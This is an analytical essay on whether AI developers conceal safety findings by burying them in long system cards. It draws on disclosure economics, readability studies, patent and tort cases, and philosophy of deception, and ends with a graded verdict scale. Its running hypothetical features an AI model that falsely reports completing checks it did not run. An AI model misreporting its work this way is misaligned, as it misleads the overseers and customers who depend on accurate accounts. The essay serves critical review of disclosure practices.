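That result alone would not show that the footnote was to blame. The managers might have missed the fact anywhere, or seen it and thought it unimportant. The reviewer therefore needs a second group of 60, assigned at random, who receive the same card with the 30-word sentence about false reports added to its summary. The outcome might look like this:

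| Version of the card | Readers who found the fact | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote on page 171 only | 6 of 60 | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Footnote and summary sentence | 42 of 60 | 70% | 57% to 80% |

The difference is 60 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 44 to 71, which is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Both groups had the same fact and the same time, so the developer would have to accept that the summary sentence made the difference. With 60 readers in each group and 6 successes in the first, the second group needs about 15 successes before the improvement is clearly more than luck, so the reviewer could not have drawn that conclusion if only 12 people had found the fact in the second version. A low rate in both groups would suggest that the summary sentence had failed, perhaps because of its wording.

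Adding a third group of managers, who receive a card with the footnote deleted, would directly test whether the developer obscured the fact in the IASB's sense. Under that definition, the footnote obscured the fact if it affected readers in much the same way as omitting the fact would have. Managers in all three groups would also say whether they would let the model install updates unsupervised. If about as many said yes with the footnote as without it, and far fewer said yes when the sentence was in the summary, the footnote had almost no effect on their decisions. With 60 managers in each group, though, the test would reliably detect only large differences. If about half of the managers say yes, the true difference between two groups has to be about 25 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

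The test conditions favour the developer, because readers know their answers are being checked and have half an hour with nothing else to do. A manager choosing software at work may not open the card at all, so the true share of readers who learn the fact from the footnote is probably lower than the measured one. The reviewer should not correct for this, since the developer could dispute any figure. Testing two versions would take 120 readers half an hour each, or 60 hours in total, so a developer could easily run the test on a draft before publication.

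## Telling deliberate over-disclosure from honest thoroughness

A findability test can show that almost no readers found a fact in a footnote, but not why the developer put it there or why the card is 240 pages long. Some companies may practice strategic over-disclosure, padding a report so that an unwelcome fact goes unnoticed. Others publish long reports because a rule required them to include everything, or a lawyer or conscientious researcher insisted on it. The resulting documents can be nearly identical, so a reviewer needs more evidence than page count to judge motive.

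### Why a truthful seller might say too much

In economic theory, a seller who cannot lie has a reason to tell buyers too much. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, modelled a buyer who has limited time to study a product before deciding about it.

Suppose an IT manager would gain 100 from buying the model if its reports are honest and lose 300 if they are not. She breaks even when the chance of honesty is 75%. She puts it at 85%, so without further information she buys, and her expected gain is 40. If she could learn the truth first, she would buy only an honest model, and her expected gain would rise to 85. Learning the truth is therefore worth 45 to her. The seller already has the sale and would lose it 15% of the time if she learned the truth, so it would not raise the subject unless required to.

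Now suppose a rule forces the seller to disclose its honesty test results. The seller complies, but adds other true topics that have no bearing on the manager's decision. She can study only two topics properly, and finding out whether a topic matters takes her 1 unit of effort.

| Topics disclosed | Average cost of finding the one that matters | What the manager does | Chance that the seller loses the sale |
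|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | Searches until she finds it | 15% |
| 50 | 25.5 | Searches until she finds it | 15% |
| 100 | 50.5 | Studies two topics at random | 0.3% |

Padding the document to 50 topics gains the seller nothing. With 100, finding the truth would cost the buyer more than it is worth to her, so she picks two topics at random and has a 2% chance of choosing the right one. If the sale is worth $100,000 to the seller, the 99 extra topics save it $14,700 on average, so adding them is profitable if each costs less than about $148 to write. A developer that has already run hundreds of tests can write up another for less. Persson proves that, in general, as extra topics become cheaper, the seller adds more of them and the buyer does worse.

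In this theory, a seller can have a reason to bury information even when it has no bad news. It does not know what the buyer would conclude from studying the topic, but it knows she already intends to buy, so learning more can only lose it the sale. A developer therefore has a reason to bury an unfinished investigation as well as a confirmed fault. If the buyer is inclined to refuse, the seller does best by pointing her to the most promising features and explaining them well. A company that gave doubtful customers a short, clear briefing and committed ones a 300-page report would be behaving as the theory predicts, though sales staff might do the same without meaning to hide anything.

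Overload can also happen when nobody wants it. In another version of the model, many sellers compete for one buyer's attention. Each considers only its own chance of being noticed, and when messages become easy enough to send, the buyer stops sorting them and chooses at random. Persson compares this to pollution. The same could happen inside a company if a dozen teams each contribute a chapter to a system card and nobody considers how much attention their pages take from the other chapters. An editor responsible for the whole card would cut some of those pages.

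Requiring plain language may not be enough either, because a seller can complicate the product itself. A landlord can replace a single rent with separate charges for maintenance, parking and laundry, each clearly stated but too small to change a tenant's mind. Similarly, an AI developer could offer a model in twenty configurations, each with its own error rate.

Persson's real-world examples are suggestive but do not test the theory. The Pew Health Group looked at checking accounts at the ten largest American banks and found that the median disclosure statement was 111 pages. None of them put the key information about fees on a single page. Banks that wanted to hide their fees might write this way, but so might lawyers trying to cover every contingency.

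### Hard-to-read bad news

In 1998 the investor Warren Buffett suggested several reasons why he could not understand some company disclosures. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* quotes him as saying that the writer might not understand the subject either, or that an unscrupulous company might not want investors to understand something "it feels legally obligated to touch upon". Accounting researchers have been trying to tell these explanations apart.

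Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, found that companies with lower earnings filed longer annual reports that were harder to read. He measured difficulty with the Fog index, which uses sentence length and syllable counts to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. According to the University of Michigan's *Firms with hard-to-read annual reports have lower earnings*, a company's report in his sample of more than 55,000 annual observations also tended to become harder to read when its earnings fell from the year before. This year-to-year comparison is more informative because a company's industry and house style rarely change much in a year.

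Li said that managers "may be" choosing difficult prose to hide bad news, and his evidence does not support a stronger claim. A company that has lost money usually has more to explain, such as a lawsuit, a closed factory or a new loan, which takes longer sentences and more pages. Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, weighed several rival explanations in the same journal issue as Li's paper. A later review, *The Fog Index in Accounting Research Contributions and Challenges*, notes that readability studies struggle to separate difficult wording from other kinds of complexity.

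An experiment can give more direct evidence of motive. Asay, Libby and Rennekamp (2018), in *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures*, studied how experienced managers describe good and bad company performance. The managers' bad news was harder to read than their good news, but only when they had a stronger motive to make themselves look good. Asay and colleagues concluded that the managers had mainly put more effort into making good news readable, and had not set out to obscure poor results. When the news was bad, managers also wrote more about the future, gave reasons for the poor performance, and used fewer personal pronouns.

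The experiment suggests an explanation between fraud and accident for why the invented card has a long chapter on honest answers and a dense footnote on false reports. The staff may have polished the chapter they were proud of and left the footnote as an engineer first typed it. Readers would be just as badly informed, but a reviewer who called the footnote a deliberate obstacle would probably be wrong about the intent.

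Some writing is complex because its subject is complex. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate that kind of complexity from obfuscation in quarterly calls with investors. On these calls, managers deliver prepared remarks and then talk with analysts unscripted, so the script can be compared with other language about the same business. The gap in knowledge between better- and worse-informed investors tended to be smaller when managers' language was complex in an informative way and larger when it was complex in an obfuscating way. Arnold (2018), in a digest with the same title for investment professionals, reports that the obfuscating part went with a decline of as much as 12% in how easily investors could trade the shares, based on median values.

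In a follow-up study, *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, Huang and Bushee (2019) found that obfuscating language tended to precede weaker earnings growth, while informative complexity tended to precede stronger growth. A readability score that combines the two can therefore hide both patterns. Both components are statistical estimates, and neither can show what a particular manager intended on a particular call.

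A reviewer of system cards can compare the developer's description of a model's failures with that of an outside laboratory that tested the same model. If both needed the same technical terms, the subject is probably hard. If the laboratory wrote that the model "claimed to have run checks it had not run", and the developer wrote about reports that "did not match the execution logs", the developer could have written more plainly. The reason could still be carelessness or the habits of engineers.

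Obscuring bad news may not work very well. American Accounting Association (2017) describes research by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp in which investors who read a less readable account of poor results judged the company more harshly. They may have discounted the managers' promises of recovery or relied more on outside sources. The University of Iowa's *Study finds clearly written financial statements are good* reports a study in which Asay gave 203 stock traders clear or unclear versions of a real company's disclosures, and warns that companies with unclear filings lose control of their message. But these investors were shown the bad news, and a company gains more from burying a fact if readers never reach it. In the laboratory number game, players who were suspicious of complicated reports still guessed too high.

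### Length that rules and lawsuits produce

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, analysed 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 American companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median length rose from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, and new requirements explain most of the growth. The reports also became more repetitive and generic, and the share of hard numbers fell.

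Dyer and colleagues used a statistical method that looks at which words occur together to sort the text of the reports into 150 topics. Three topics accounted for virtually all the growth in length: the valuation of assets at market prices, the company's internal financial controls, and risk factors. Each grew sharply in the year when a new rule on it took effect. Company size, business complexity, foreign operations and the risk of being sued helped explain why some reports were longer than others in any one year, but not why nearly all of them kept growing.

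Given these findings, a reviewer should be slow to infer a motive from length. Companies to which a rule was less relevant still wrote a good deal in response to it, often in generic, repetitive text, especially on risks and controls. A company with nothing to hide can therefore produce a document as long and repetitive as one written to hide something. Dyer and colleagues describe trends and do not claim to know whether the added text helped or harmed investors.

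American law also rewards companies for publishing warnings. Under the bespeaks-caution doctrine, which judges developed, a company can defend an optimistic forecast by pointing to specific warnings that accompanied it, because a reasonable investor would have considered both. Under a safe harbour added by the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot sue over a forecast if the company identified it as one and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements". The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so an AI developer making one has to rely on the judges' doctrine.

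Generic warnings aren't supposed to protect a company in court, but a drafter can't be sure which ones a judge will find specific enough, so the cautious course is to include them all. Suppose an extra warning costs $500 to draft and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating a $20 million claim. The warning is worth $2,000 to the company on average, and investors, not the company, spend the time reading it. Lawyers who make this calculation want a judge to be able to find each warning years later. They may not care whether investors notice it now, but their purpose doesn't depend on investors missing it.

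Fear of liability probably explains what risk sections contain better than why they have grown, since litigation risk contributed little to the trend that Dyer and colleagues measured. It is also a poor excuse for burying a particular serious hazard. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to print a warning somewhere, but no reason to leave it out of the summary, where it would protect the company at least as well.

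### Buried references in patent applications

Patent law deals with intent more directly. A US applicant must tell the Patent Office about any material earlier invention or publication it knows of. If the applicant withholds one to deceive the examiner, a court can find inequitable conduct and refuse to enforce the whole patent. Examiners have little time, so an applicant can be tempted to submit the damaging document among hundreds of others.

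Cantor Fitzgerald, a bond broker, did something close to this, according to *Espeed, Inc. v. Brokertec Usa, L.l.c* (2007), a decision of the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patent cases. Cantor had used trading software called the Super System since 1993 but did not mention it when applying for a patent on an automated trading method in 1996. Its outside lawyers learned of the omission while preparing to enforce the resulting patent against a rival, and Cantor dropped the suit. To avoid the same problem with a related application, Cantor gave the examiner three declarations and 1,139 pages of exhibits, including parts of the software's source code.

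One declaration stated that the Super System "did not include new rules". The new rules limited exclusive trading rights, which was perhaps the main object of the invention. The software did contain code for such rules, and a persistent examiner could have found snippets of it in the exhibits. The trial judge called the exhibits a "blizzard of paper", and the Federal Circuit agreed that, together with the false declaration, they gave the examiner the impression that he did not need to look further. Cantor argued that nobody who meant to deceive would have handed over the code, but the judges rejected this argument and upheld the finding of intent.

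In *Molins PLC v. Textron, Inc.* (1995), Judge Lourie, writing for the same court, held that a large number of documents was not enough to prove intent to deceive. But the court did uphold a finding that Whitson, an in-house patent agent at the British manufacturer Molins, had intended to deceive the American patent office. Whitson knew of articles by William Wagenseil describing a similar automated machining system. He told foreign patent offices that they were the closest earlier work, but cited nothing to the American office in 13 years.

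After Whitson retired, his successor found the articles in the files. He and the company's American lawyer then sent the Patent Office an 11-page list of 94 references, including Wagenseil, without noting which ones mattered. The trial judge held that they had buried Wagenseil and that this amounted to withholding it. The appeals court reversed that finding. Burying a reference "can be probative of bad faith", Lourie wrote, but the two men had disclosed it fairly soon, had later supplied translations and short comments, and had not misdescribed anything. The examiner had initialed every reference. The court also repeated the rule that an applicant has not withheld a reference if the examiner had it, regardless of how the examiner got it.

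The two decisions also describe earlier cases, and the amount of paper does not predict the results:

| Case | What the examiner received | What the applicant said about it | Finding on burying or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Penn Yan* (1972) | A list of 13 references | Wrongly implied that the last one was an old patent found before the application | Inequitable conduct |
| *Molins* (1995) | A list of 94 references | Nothing at first, then translations and brief comments | No proof of intent |
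| *Semiconductor Energy* (2000) | A complete Japanese document | Translated one page of the less important parts | Inequitable conduct |
| *eSpeed* (2007) | 1,139 pages of exhibits | Falsely denied what some of the pages contained | Inequitable conduct |

In *Penn Yan*, thirteen references were too many because the applicant had misdescribed the one that mattered. *Semiconductor Energy* is perhaps the best guide to system cards, because the applicant gave the examiner an accurate but selective summary of a document the examiner could not read. A card whose summary reports every reassuring result but omits the main failure has much the same effect on a reader who cannot follow the technical chapters.

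Since these decisions, the Federal Circuit's *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011) has made intent harder to prove. An accuser must now generally show that the Patent Office would have refused the patent if it had known the truth, and must separately prove intent with clear and convincing evidence. Until the accuser proves intent, the applicant does not have to explain itself, and its failure to explain does not prove intent. The court made an exception to the first requirement for serious misconduct such as an unmistakably false affidavit, so Cantor might well lose under the new rule too.

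Critics of AI companies should not accept the defence in *Molins* in full. The court presumed that the examiner had considered all 94 references because the law required him to, but nobody is required to read a system card. Patent applicants also have an innocent reason to submit long lists, since they can lose the patent if they leave something out. The Patent Office does now charge extra for the longest lists.

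### Signs of purpose

The studies and cases suggest several signs that a reviewer can look for, and they differ greatly in strength.

| Sign | How strong it is | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| An internal message gives an improper reason for moving the fact | Very strong | The quotation leaves out its context |
| The company told its board, a regulator or a large customer that the fact was important, but played it down in public | Strong | The details would have helped attackers |
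| The fact moved back or shrank between drafts or editions while good news kept its place | Strong if the result stayed the same | New tests changed the result, or the whole report moved around |
| The launch post contradicts the annex | Strong evidence of a misleading message, moderate evidence of intent | Marketing staff had not read the annex |
| Bad news is longer-winded or harder to read than good news | Weak | The failure took more explaining, or staff polished the good news |
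| The report is very long | Close to none | The developer ran more tests or had more requirements to meet |

Some signs of deliberate burying are much stronger evidence than others, but a reviewer can find several and still not have a case. As an illustration with guessed percentages, suppose a reviewer starts by assuming that one buried fact in ten is deliberate. If long-winded bad news occurs in 80% of deliberate cases and 60% of innocent ones, finding it raises the probability from 10% to only 13%. If a fact disappears from the summary between drafts, with the result unchanged, in 60% of deliberate cases and 10% of innocent ones, finding that on its own raises the probability to 40%. Finding both signs, if they arise independently, raises it to 47%, still slightly less than even.

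Internal messages are the best evidence of intent, but outsiders usually see them only after a leak or a lawsuit, so their absence proves little. Courts can infer intent without them. In *Molins*, the trial judge had no "smoking memos" against Whitson and inferred intent from what he had told the foreign offices. AI developers also address several audiences, so a reviewer can sometimes compare a technical document with the developer's customer contracts, regulatory filings or published risk assessments.

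Drafts are easier to interpret than finished documents because they show what the developer chose to change. Suppose an early draft of the invented card had the 30-word sentence about false reports in its summary, the published card had only the footnote on page 171, and the developer says it had to shorten the summary. If the published summary is half a page longer than the draft's, with new benchmark scores added, that explanation fails and the reviewer should press for another. Without drafts, a reviewer can compare successive editions to see whether a result was moved further back as it got worse. For example, the card for the previous model might report one false report in 50 runs on page 3, while the new card reports 7 in 50 on page 171.

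When the launch post contradicts the annex, the reviewer should find out whether the same people approved both. Cantor could hardly claim ignorance, because the people who signed the declarations said they were among the inventors, and the trial judge found that the applicants knew what the software contained. But the writer of a launch post may never have read the technical chapters. The contradiction is much more serious if a safety executive read page 171 and then approved the phrase "our safest model yet".

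A company's response to a complaint can also help distinguish concealment from an honest mistake. Cantor and the two Molins men all had a second chance to disclose what their companies had left out. The Molins men supplied the articles and later translated and described them, while Cantor submitted a false statement. A developer that moves the finding into the summary within days has done what an honest author would do. One that defends the footnote, or rewrites it but leaves the launch post unchanged, gives a reviewer more reason to doubt that the original placement was a mistake.

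### Why AI reports are long

Persson's theory of deliberate padding depends on a rule that forces the seller to disclose. Much of what developers put in system cards is voluntary, or follows from promises in their own safety frameworks. A developer that wanted nobody to know about a failure could omit it, as Meta omitted the numbers from its expert tests for Llama 4. Publishing the failure is therefore modest evidence of good faith. The evidence is weaker if outside testers already know the result, if staff might leak it, or if the company's framework commits it to report, because the developer may then see a footnote as the least bad option.

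Most of the growth in model cards' length seems to have ordinary causes. The first model cards described programs too simple to need chapters on cyberattack skills or model welfare. Anthropic's commitment to update its risk analysis for more capable models also adds pages, much as new rules lengthened annual reports. Critics can easily spot a missing chapter, but few will complain about a superfluous one, so a developer that wants a good reputation has a reason to include even superfluous chapters.

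The overall form of Anthropic's recent cards shows few of the stronger signs of deliberate over-disclosure. The launch post for Fable 5 directed readers to a numbered section on misaligned behaviour, which would be an odd choice if Anthropic wanted to hide that material. Its next card was a third shorter and had a summary twice as long, and a company relying on volume to hide its failures would not have made those changes.

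The alignment chapter is 70 pages shorter in the later card, and a reviewer would want to know what happened to each adverse finding in the missing pages. Anthropic might have fixed the problem, moved the finding into the summary, or dropped a duplicate. If it removed the unfavourable findings and kept the reassuring ones while the model behaved as before, that would be a much better reason for suspicion than the length of the earlier card.

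Unplanned overload is probably the most common explanation for cards of this size at any developer with several safety teams. Each team can justify its own chapter, but the whole card is still too long for most readers. A reviewer can ask who had the authority to shorten the card and decide what went into the summary. The problem is poor editing if nobody did, but if one executive did, that person can explain why the false reports were on page 171.

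## Whether burying a fact counts as concealing it

After measuring how few readers find a fact and looking for signs of purpose, a reviewer still has to decide whether to call the result concealment. That is a serious accusation, and a developer that printed the fact on page 171 will reply that it disclosed the fact. Philosophers have tried to distinguish hiding a fact from merely not mentioning it, and so have American tort lawyers, who deal with wrongs that victims can sue over. They disagree mainly about whether someone can hide a fact without meaning to, and whether hiding a fact from people deceives them if they end up with no belief about it.

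### Withholding, concealing and deceiving

A company withholds a fact if it knows it but doesn't share it, and conceals the fact if it acts to keep others from learning it. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, the philosopher Thomas Carson describes deception as, roughly, intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. By his account, a developer that buries a test result in a footnote hasn't lied, because a lie requires an insincere statement and the footnote is sincere. It is harder to settle whether the developer has deceived anyone.

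Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defined deception broadly in 1977. According to James Mahon's survey *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), they listed four effects that a deceiver can have on someone's beliefs. Causing one of these effects is deception by commission, and allowing it is deception by omission. The table applies their scheme to the hypothetical model that installs software updates, which falsely reported completing a check in 7 of 50 long test runs.

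| Effect on the reader | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | The launch post leads a manager to think the new model reports more honestly than the old one | A magazine writes that the model never makes false reports, and the developer lets the claim stand |
| Keeps a false belief | The developer fills the summary with good honesty scores, so a manager who trusts the reports goes on trusting them | The developer knows that a customer trusts the reports and does not correct it |
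| Loses a true belief | The developer removes a reminder from the screen, and customers forget the problem | Customers forget last year's warning, and the developer does not repeat it |
| Never gains a true belief | The developer puts the 7 failures in a footnote on page 171 | The developer never publishes the 7 failures |

Chisholm and Feehan called the bottom two rows negative deception, but Mahon has argued that they aren't deception at all. In one example from his survey, someone hides part of a newspaper so that another person won't read about a harmless earthquake abroad. She ends up ignorant of the earthquake but not mistaken about it, just as a person can be ignorant of Estonia's capital without thinking that it is Riga. On this view, the person who hid the newspaper has kept her "in the dark" without deceiving her.

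People who don't know about a product's faults usually hold a false belief about it as well. An IT manager who hasn't heard about the false reports will assume, as most people would, that when a model reports doing a check, it has done it. She would be merely uninformed only if she already distrusted the reports and checked everything herself. Mahon's definition of deceiving includes intentionally causing someone to continue in a false belief by bringing about evidence for it, and a summary full of good honesty scores is such evidence. So the footnote and the summary together can amount to deception even by his stricter standard, if the developer meant them to have that effect.

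Don Fallis (2020), in *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark*, thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on the means. He argues that you keep someone in the dark about something if and only if you intentionally cause them not to have a true belief about it. By that definition, it makes no difference whether a developer withholds a result or prints it where nobody will look. Fallis also extends the idea to degrees of belief, which suits technical prose. Suppose the manager does read the footnote saying that the model's reports "did not match the execution logs", and raises her estimate of false reports from 1% to 2%, when the test suggests about 14%. If the developer chose those words to keep her estimate low, it has kept her partly in the dark.

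People can also deceive by telling the truth. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call this a palter. A developer does something similar if it answers worries about false reports with 40 pages of accurate results on how honestly the model answers trivia questions. A communication textbook from Macmillan goes further and defines deception to include intentionally making a message "unnecessarily irrelevant or ambiguous".

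Carson thinks withholding information can also become deception if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money and does not mention it. AI developers make such a promise when they commit in a safety framework to reporting certain results. In a review of Carson's *Lying and Deception* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon agreed that the adviser deceives her client if she intends him to believe that no more savings are available, but he doubted that failing to meet an expectation proves that she intends this.

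The two men agree on an example that is closer to a system card. Someone solemnly asserts a claim he believes but leaves out serious reasons he knows of to doubt it, because he wants his audience to think the evidence is strong and unambiguous. Both call this attempted deception, though Mahon would not call it withholding. A developer may sincerely believe a risk is "very low" and still deceive its readers about how good the evidence is. This distinction helps in judging risk conclusions, since the developer can defend the conclusion itself almost indefinitely.

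### How tort law separates silence from hiding

Courts often adopt the wording of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the rules that judges have developed. Under section 551, a person who stays silent in a business deal is liable only if he had a duty to tell the other party. Under section 550, someone who intentionally prevents the other party from acquiring material information is liable for the resulting financial loss as though he had denied the fact, even if he had no duty to disclose it. Under section 529, a half-truth is fraudulent if its maker knows or believes that it is materially misleading without the part he left out.

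Disputes over houses and land show the difference between staying silent about a defect and hiding it. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank*, a Massachusetts court did not hold a seller liable for saying nothing about termites. New York Appellate Digest's *A Seller of Real Property Can Remain Silent About Defects* describes a suit against sellers who allegedly fitted new plywood over water-damaged wood. The court let the suit continue because the sellers were free to say nothing about the damage, but not to thwart the buyers' discovery of it.

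In the Restatement's closest example to a long report, a seller stacks aluminium sheets to hide defective ones in the middle of the pile. Roberts (1979) quotes it with approval in the Oregon appeals case *Paul v. Kelley*. The seller is liable even though the buyer could have lifted off the top sheets, just as a reader can turn to page 171. The comparison is imperfect because the buyer has no table of contents to consult and receives no written notice of the defect.

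The sellers in *Paul v. Kelley* had allegedly filled in a drainage ditch, although the city had told them that a storm sewer would have to replace it. They then sold the land to a buyer who planned to divide it into lots. They argued that the buyer was protected because the sale depended on the city approving those plans, and the city would presumably have mentioned the ditch. Roberts answered that the chance of somebody discovering the truth in time does not excuse people who have hidden it. The ruling only allowed the suit to go ahead, so the allegations were still unproven, but the principle is directly relevant to developers who expect journalists to find what customers miss.

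A federal case shows that concealment can be fraud even when nobody has told a lie. Daniel Colton and Dennis Laskin, two Maryland property developers, had defaulted on a $3.1 million loan. The Resolution Trust Corporation, a federal agency, was selling off the assets of the bank that had made the loan. Laskin had earlier put $10 million of his own money into a family trust. The partners arranged for the trust to buy the loan through a shell company for $1.5 million, and on the same day they sold the property to Walmart for $3.59 million. Prosecutors conceded that neither man had made a false statement to the agency. In *United States of America v. Daniel I. Colton* (Motz, 2000), the court upheld Colton's conviction for conspiracy because fraud includes acts "intended to hide information, mislead, avoid suspicion, or prevent further inquiry". Silence alone does not qualify unless there is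 a duty to speak. Motz also quoted a Maryland court's requirement that concealment be "intentional and effective".

Contract law requires a little less. *Nondisclosure (Revised)*, a law lecture, explains that under section 160 of the equivalent Restatement for contracts, an action counts as a statement that a fact does not exist if the person intended it to keep the other party from learning the fact, or knew that it was likely to. A reviewer of system cards can establish knowledge much more easily than intent. A developer that ran a findability test on its draft, saw that 10% of IT managers found the footnote, and published the card unchanged knew that readers would probably miss it.

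These rules protect people who make deals, and most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have made no deal with its developer. Courts have extended the rules a little. According to the Maryland Courts, the people who had allegedly hidden a cemetery in a yard owed later buyers, as well as the first ones, a duty not to conceal it, but that duty still covers only buyers. The residents near the hypothetical chemical plant could use the same concepts to judge a safety report, but they probably couldn't sue under these rules.

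### The case for calling it concealment

Choosing where to put a fact in a report is poor evidence of concealment by itself, because every fact has to go somewhere. Critics can argue that a developer that prints a result must choose its position and so has done more than keep quiet, which seems to put the developer on the wrong side of Motz's distinction. But the staff who wrote Anthropic's 317-page card chose positions for thousands of facts, and nobody thinks they concealed all the ones that weren't at the front. Similarly, stacking aluminium sheets is normal, and it becomes wrong only when the seller does it to hide the bad ones.

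The better argument for counting burial as concealment is based on its effect. A footnote that changes nobody's decision helps readers no more than an omission would, which is why accountants treat the two alike. Fallis's *Lying and omissions* argues that half-truths and other deceptive omissions can be just as misleading and dangerous as outright lies. If a hospital's updates fail because nobody did a necessary check, the harm is the same whether the developer lied about the check, left it out or mentioned it only in a footnote.

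The developer could also have prevented the readers' ignorance more easily than the readers could. It knew the result and its importance, controlled the layout, and could have added a sentence to the summary in a few minutes. If 1,000 IT managers each spent the 4¾ hours needed to reach page 171 from the start, they would spend 4,750 hours between them, or more than two years of full-time work. It is hard to see why they should have to do this, particularly when they have no way of knowing that there is anything to find.

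Burying a fact is also safer for a company than lying about it, because the company can show that it published the fact. If printing a fact anywhere counted as disclosing it, companies could hide bad news by burying it in long documents.

### The case against

Defenders of the developer reply that the fact was disclosed and customers could have read it. A customer who installs a model on hospital systems without opening its safety report, they argue, has chosen not to know. Motz quotes an 1888 Supreme Court opinion that describes concealment as hiding facts not "equally within the knowledge or reach" of the other party, and a public footnote is within everyone's reach. This defence is strong against a professional who was looking for false reports and could have found them with an obvious search. It is weak if the developer's wording keeps that search from finding the fact, or if its summary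 gives readers no reason to look.

Experts also read long reports, but this protects customers only if word of the risk reaches someone who can prevent the harm. Until a reviewer has checked that it does, the developer is relying on others to give the warning.

A public record is useful even if few people read it at first. Once a company publishes a fact in a footnote, a journalist can quote it, a regulator can ask about it, researchers can compare it with the next year's figure, and an injured customer can use it to show what the company knew. Someone who only suspects an omission can do none of these things. This is a good reason to prefer a badly placed fact to a missing one, though it does little for customers who are harmed before anyone notices the footnote.

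The most serious objection to calling a buried fact concealed is that "concealment" would lose its meaning. A company that shreds its test results has done something different from one that prints them in a dull appendix, and readers who saw the same word used for both would take it less seriously. Developers would also notice that they got no credit for publishing a result, and some would stop publishing.

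American courts have worried about a similar incentive. LexPlug's *United States v. Ronald James Ciambrone*, a summary of a 1985 case for law students, concerns misprision, the crime of hiding someone else's felony. The court held that truthfully telling the authorities only part of what one knows is not an active step to conceal, and the summary adds that this encourages partial cooperation over silence. But under the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 914*, partial disclosure on an application form can be concealment if the applicant had a duty to disclose the rest. Most developers also offer a reassuring overview to people who will rely on it, which Ciambrone had not done.

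The objection shows that burying a fact is not always concealment, but it doesn't show that burying one is acceptable. The obvious response is to use more than one term for the practice.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an exhausted engineer put the 7 failures in a footnote without meaning to hide them, and no editor reviewed it. Chisholm and Feehan allowed for unintentional deception, and so did the philosopher Joseph Ellin, according to the notes in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*. But many philosophers think deception requires intent. They would say that the developer misled its readers, because they use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Section 550 also requires intent. Calling the footnote concealment would wrongly accuse the engineer of hiding the failures on purpose.

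A developer can deserve considerable blame for burying a risk fact even if nobody meant to hide it. *Misrepresentation and Concealment*, part of a legal treatise, explains that a careless omission can count as negligent misrepresentation. How much care a supplier of information must take depends on how people will use the information and on how large and probable the resulting losses are. So a developer that sells to hospitals should check its footnotes more carefully than one that sells to video game makers.

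Lawyers who add warnings for legal cover are harder to classify, since they don't want customers to miss anything but may foresee that they will. Carson discusses a witness who gives false testimony because he fears the defendant, but doesn't want the jury to believe him. Jennifer Lackey has argued that such a speaker is being deceptive, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Carson regards any resulting deception as an unintended side effect, and by his reasoning the lawyers haven't deceived anyone. They have been indifferent to a danger they could see, though, and judging them by intent alone would excuse them entirely.

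In the next case, the developer intends customers to miss the footnote, but the plan partly fails. It releases the model on Monday, and a journalist publishes the finding on Thursday. Of the 1,000 companies that install the model, 400 do so before the article appears, and 200 of the other 600 read the article before installing. "Conceal" and "deceive", like "persuade", imply success, so strictly the developer concealed the fact from 800 companies and only attempted to conceal it from 200. This distinction would matter a great deal in court, because a company that knew the truth has a weak claim to have lost money through ignorance of it. It should hardly affect a reviewer's opinion of the developer, which did the same thing to all 1,000 and, as Roberts held, is not excused by a chance of discovery.

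A developer might instead brief a safety regulator thoroughly and leave the public with the footnote. Concealment is always from someone, so the reviewer needs to judge separately whether the developer concealed the fault from the regulator and from the public. There are good reasons to withhold information from some people. Fallis's opening example is keeping our passwords from hackers, and a developer may fear that attackers would use the details of a fault. It could then say in its summary that the model has a fault affecting its reports, and that it has given the details only to the regulator. Readers would know that something was missing and could ask about it or delay their purchase, whereas the footnote leaves them unaware of it.

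Repetition can also make a warning less effective. Suppose the developer prints "The model can make mistakes. Check its work" under each of the 40 reports that the model sends a manager every day. After a year of working days, she has seen the warning 10,000 times and no longer notices it. Repeating a warning isn't a fault in itself, and nobody has concealed the general fact that the model can make mistakes, which she would confirm at once if asked.

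The manager hasn't learned that false reports rose from 1 run in 50 to 7 in 50, because the developer worded its warning the same way before and after the increase. The general warning is adequate, but the specific finding is still in a footnote. Those 10,000 warnings concerned a different fact, so they don't help the developer's defence.

### A graded verdict

A four-grade scale fits these cases better than a choice between "disclosed" and "concealed". Each rating covers one material fact and one group of readers.

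| Verdict | Conditions | Example with the update model |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate disclosure | At least half of the readers who need the fact find and understand it | The summary reports the false claims in plain words, and 70% of managers find them |
| Poor disclosure | Fewer than half find it, but the developer didn't foresee this, or nothing gives readers a false impression | The result is only in the footnote, 10% find it, and nobody at the developer thought about who would look there |
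| Culpable obscuring | Fewer than half find it, readers get a false impression, and the developer knew this was likely or ignored clear warnings | The developer's own test shows that 10% find the footnote, and it publishes the card unchanged beside the claim "our safest model yet" |
| Concealment | Fewer than half find it because the developer arranged the document so that they wouldn't | A manager orders staff to move the result out of the summary so that customers won't ask about it |

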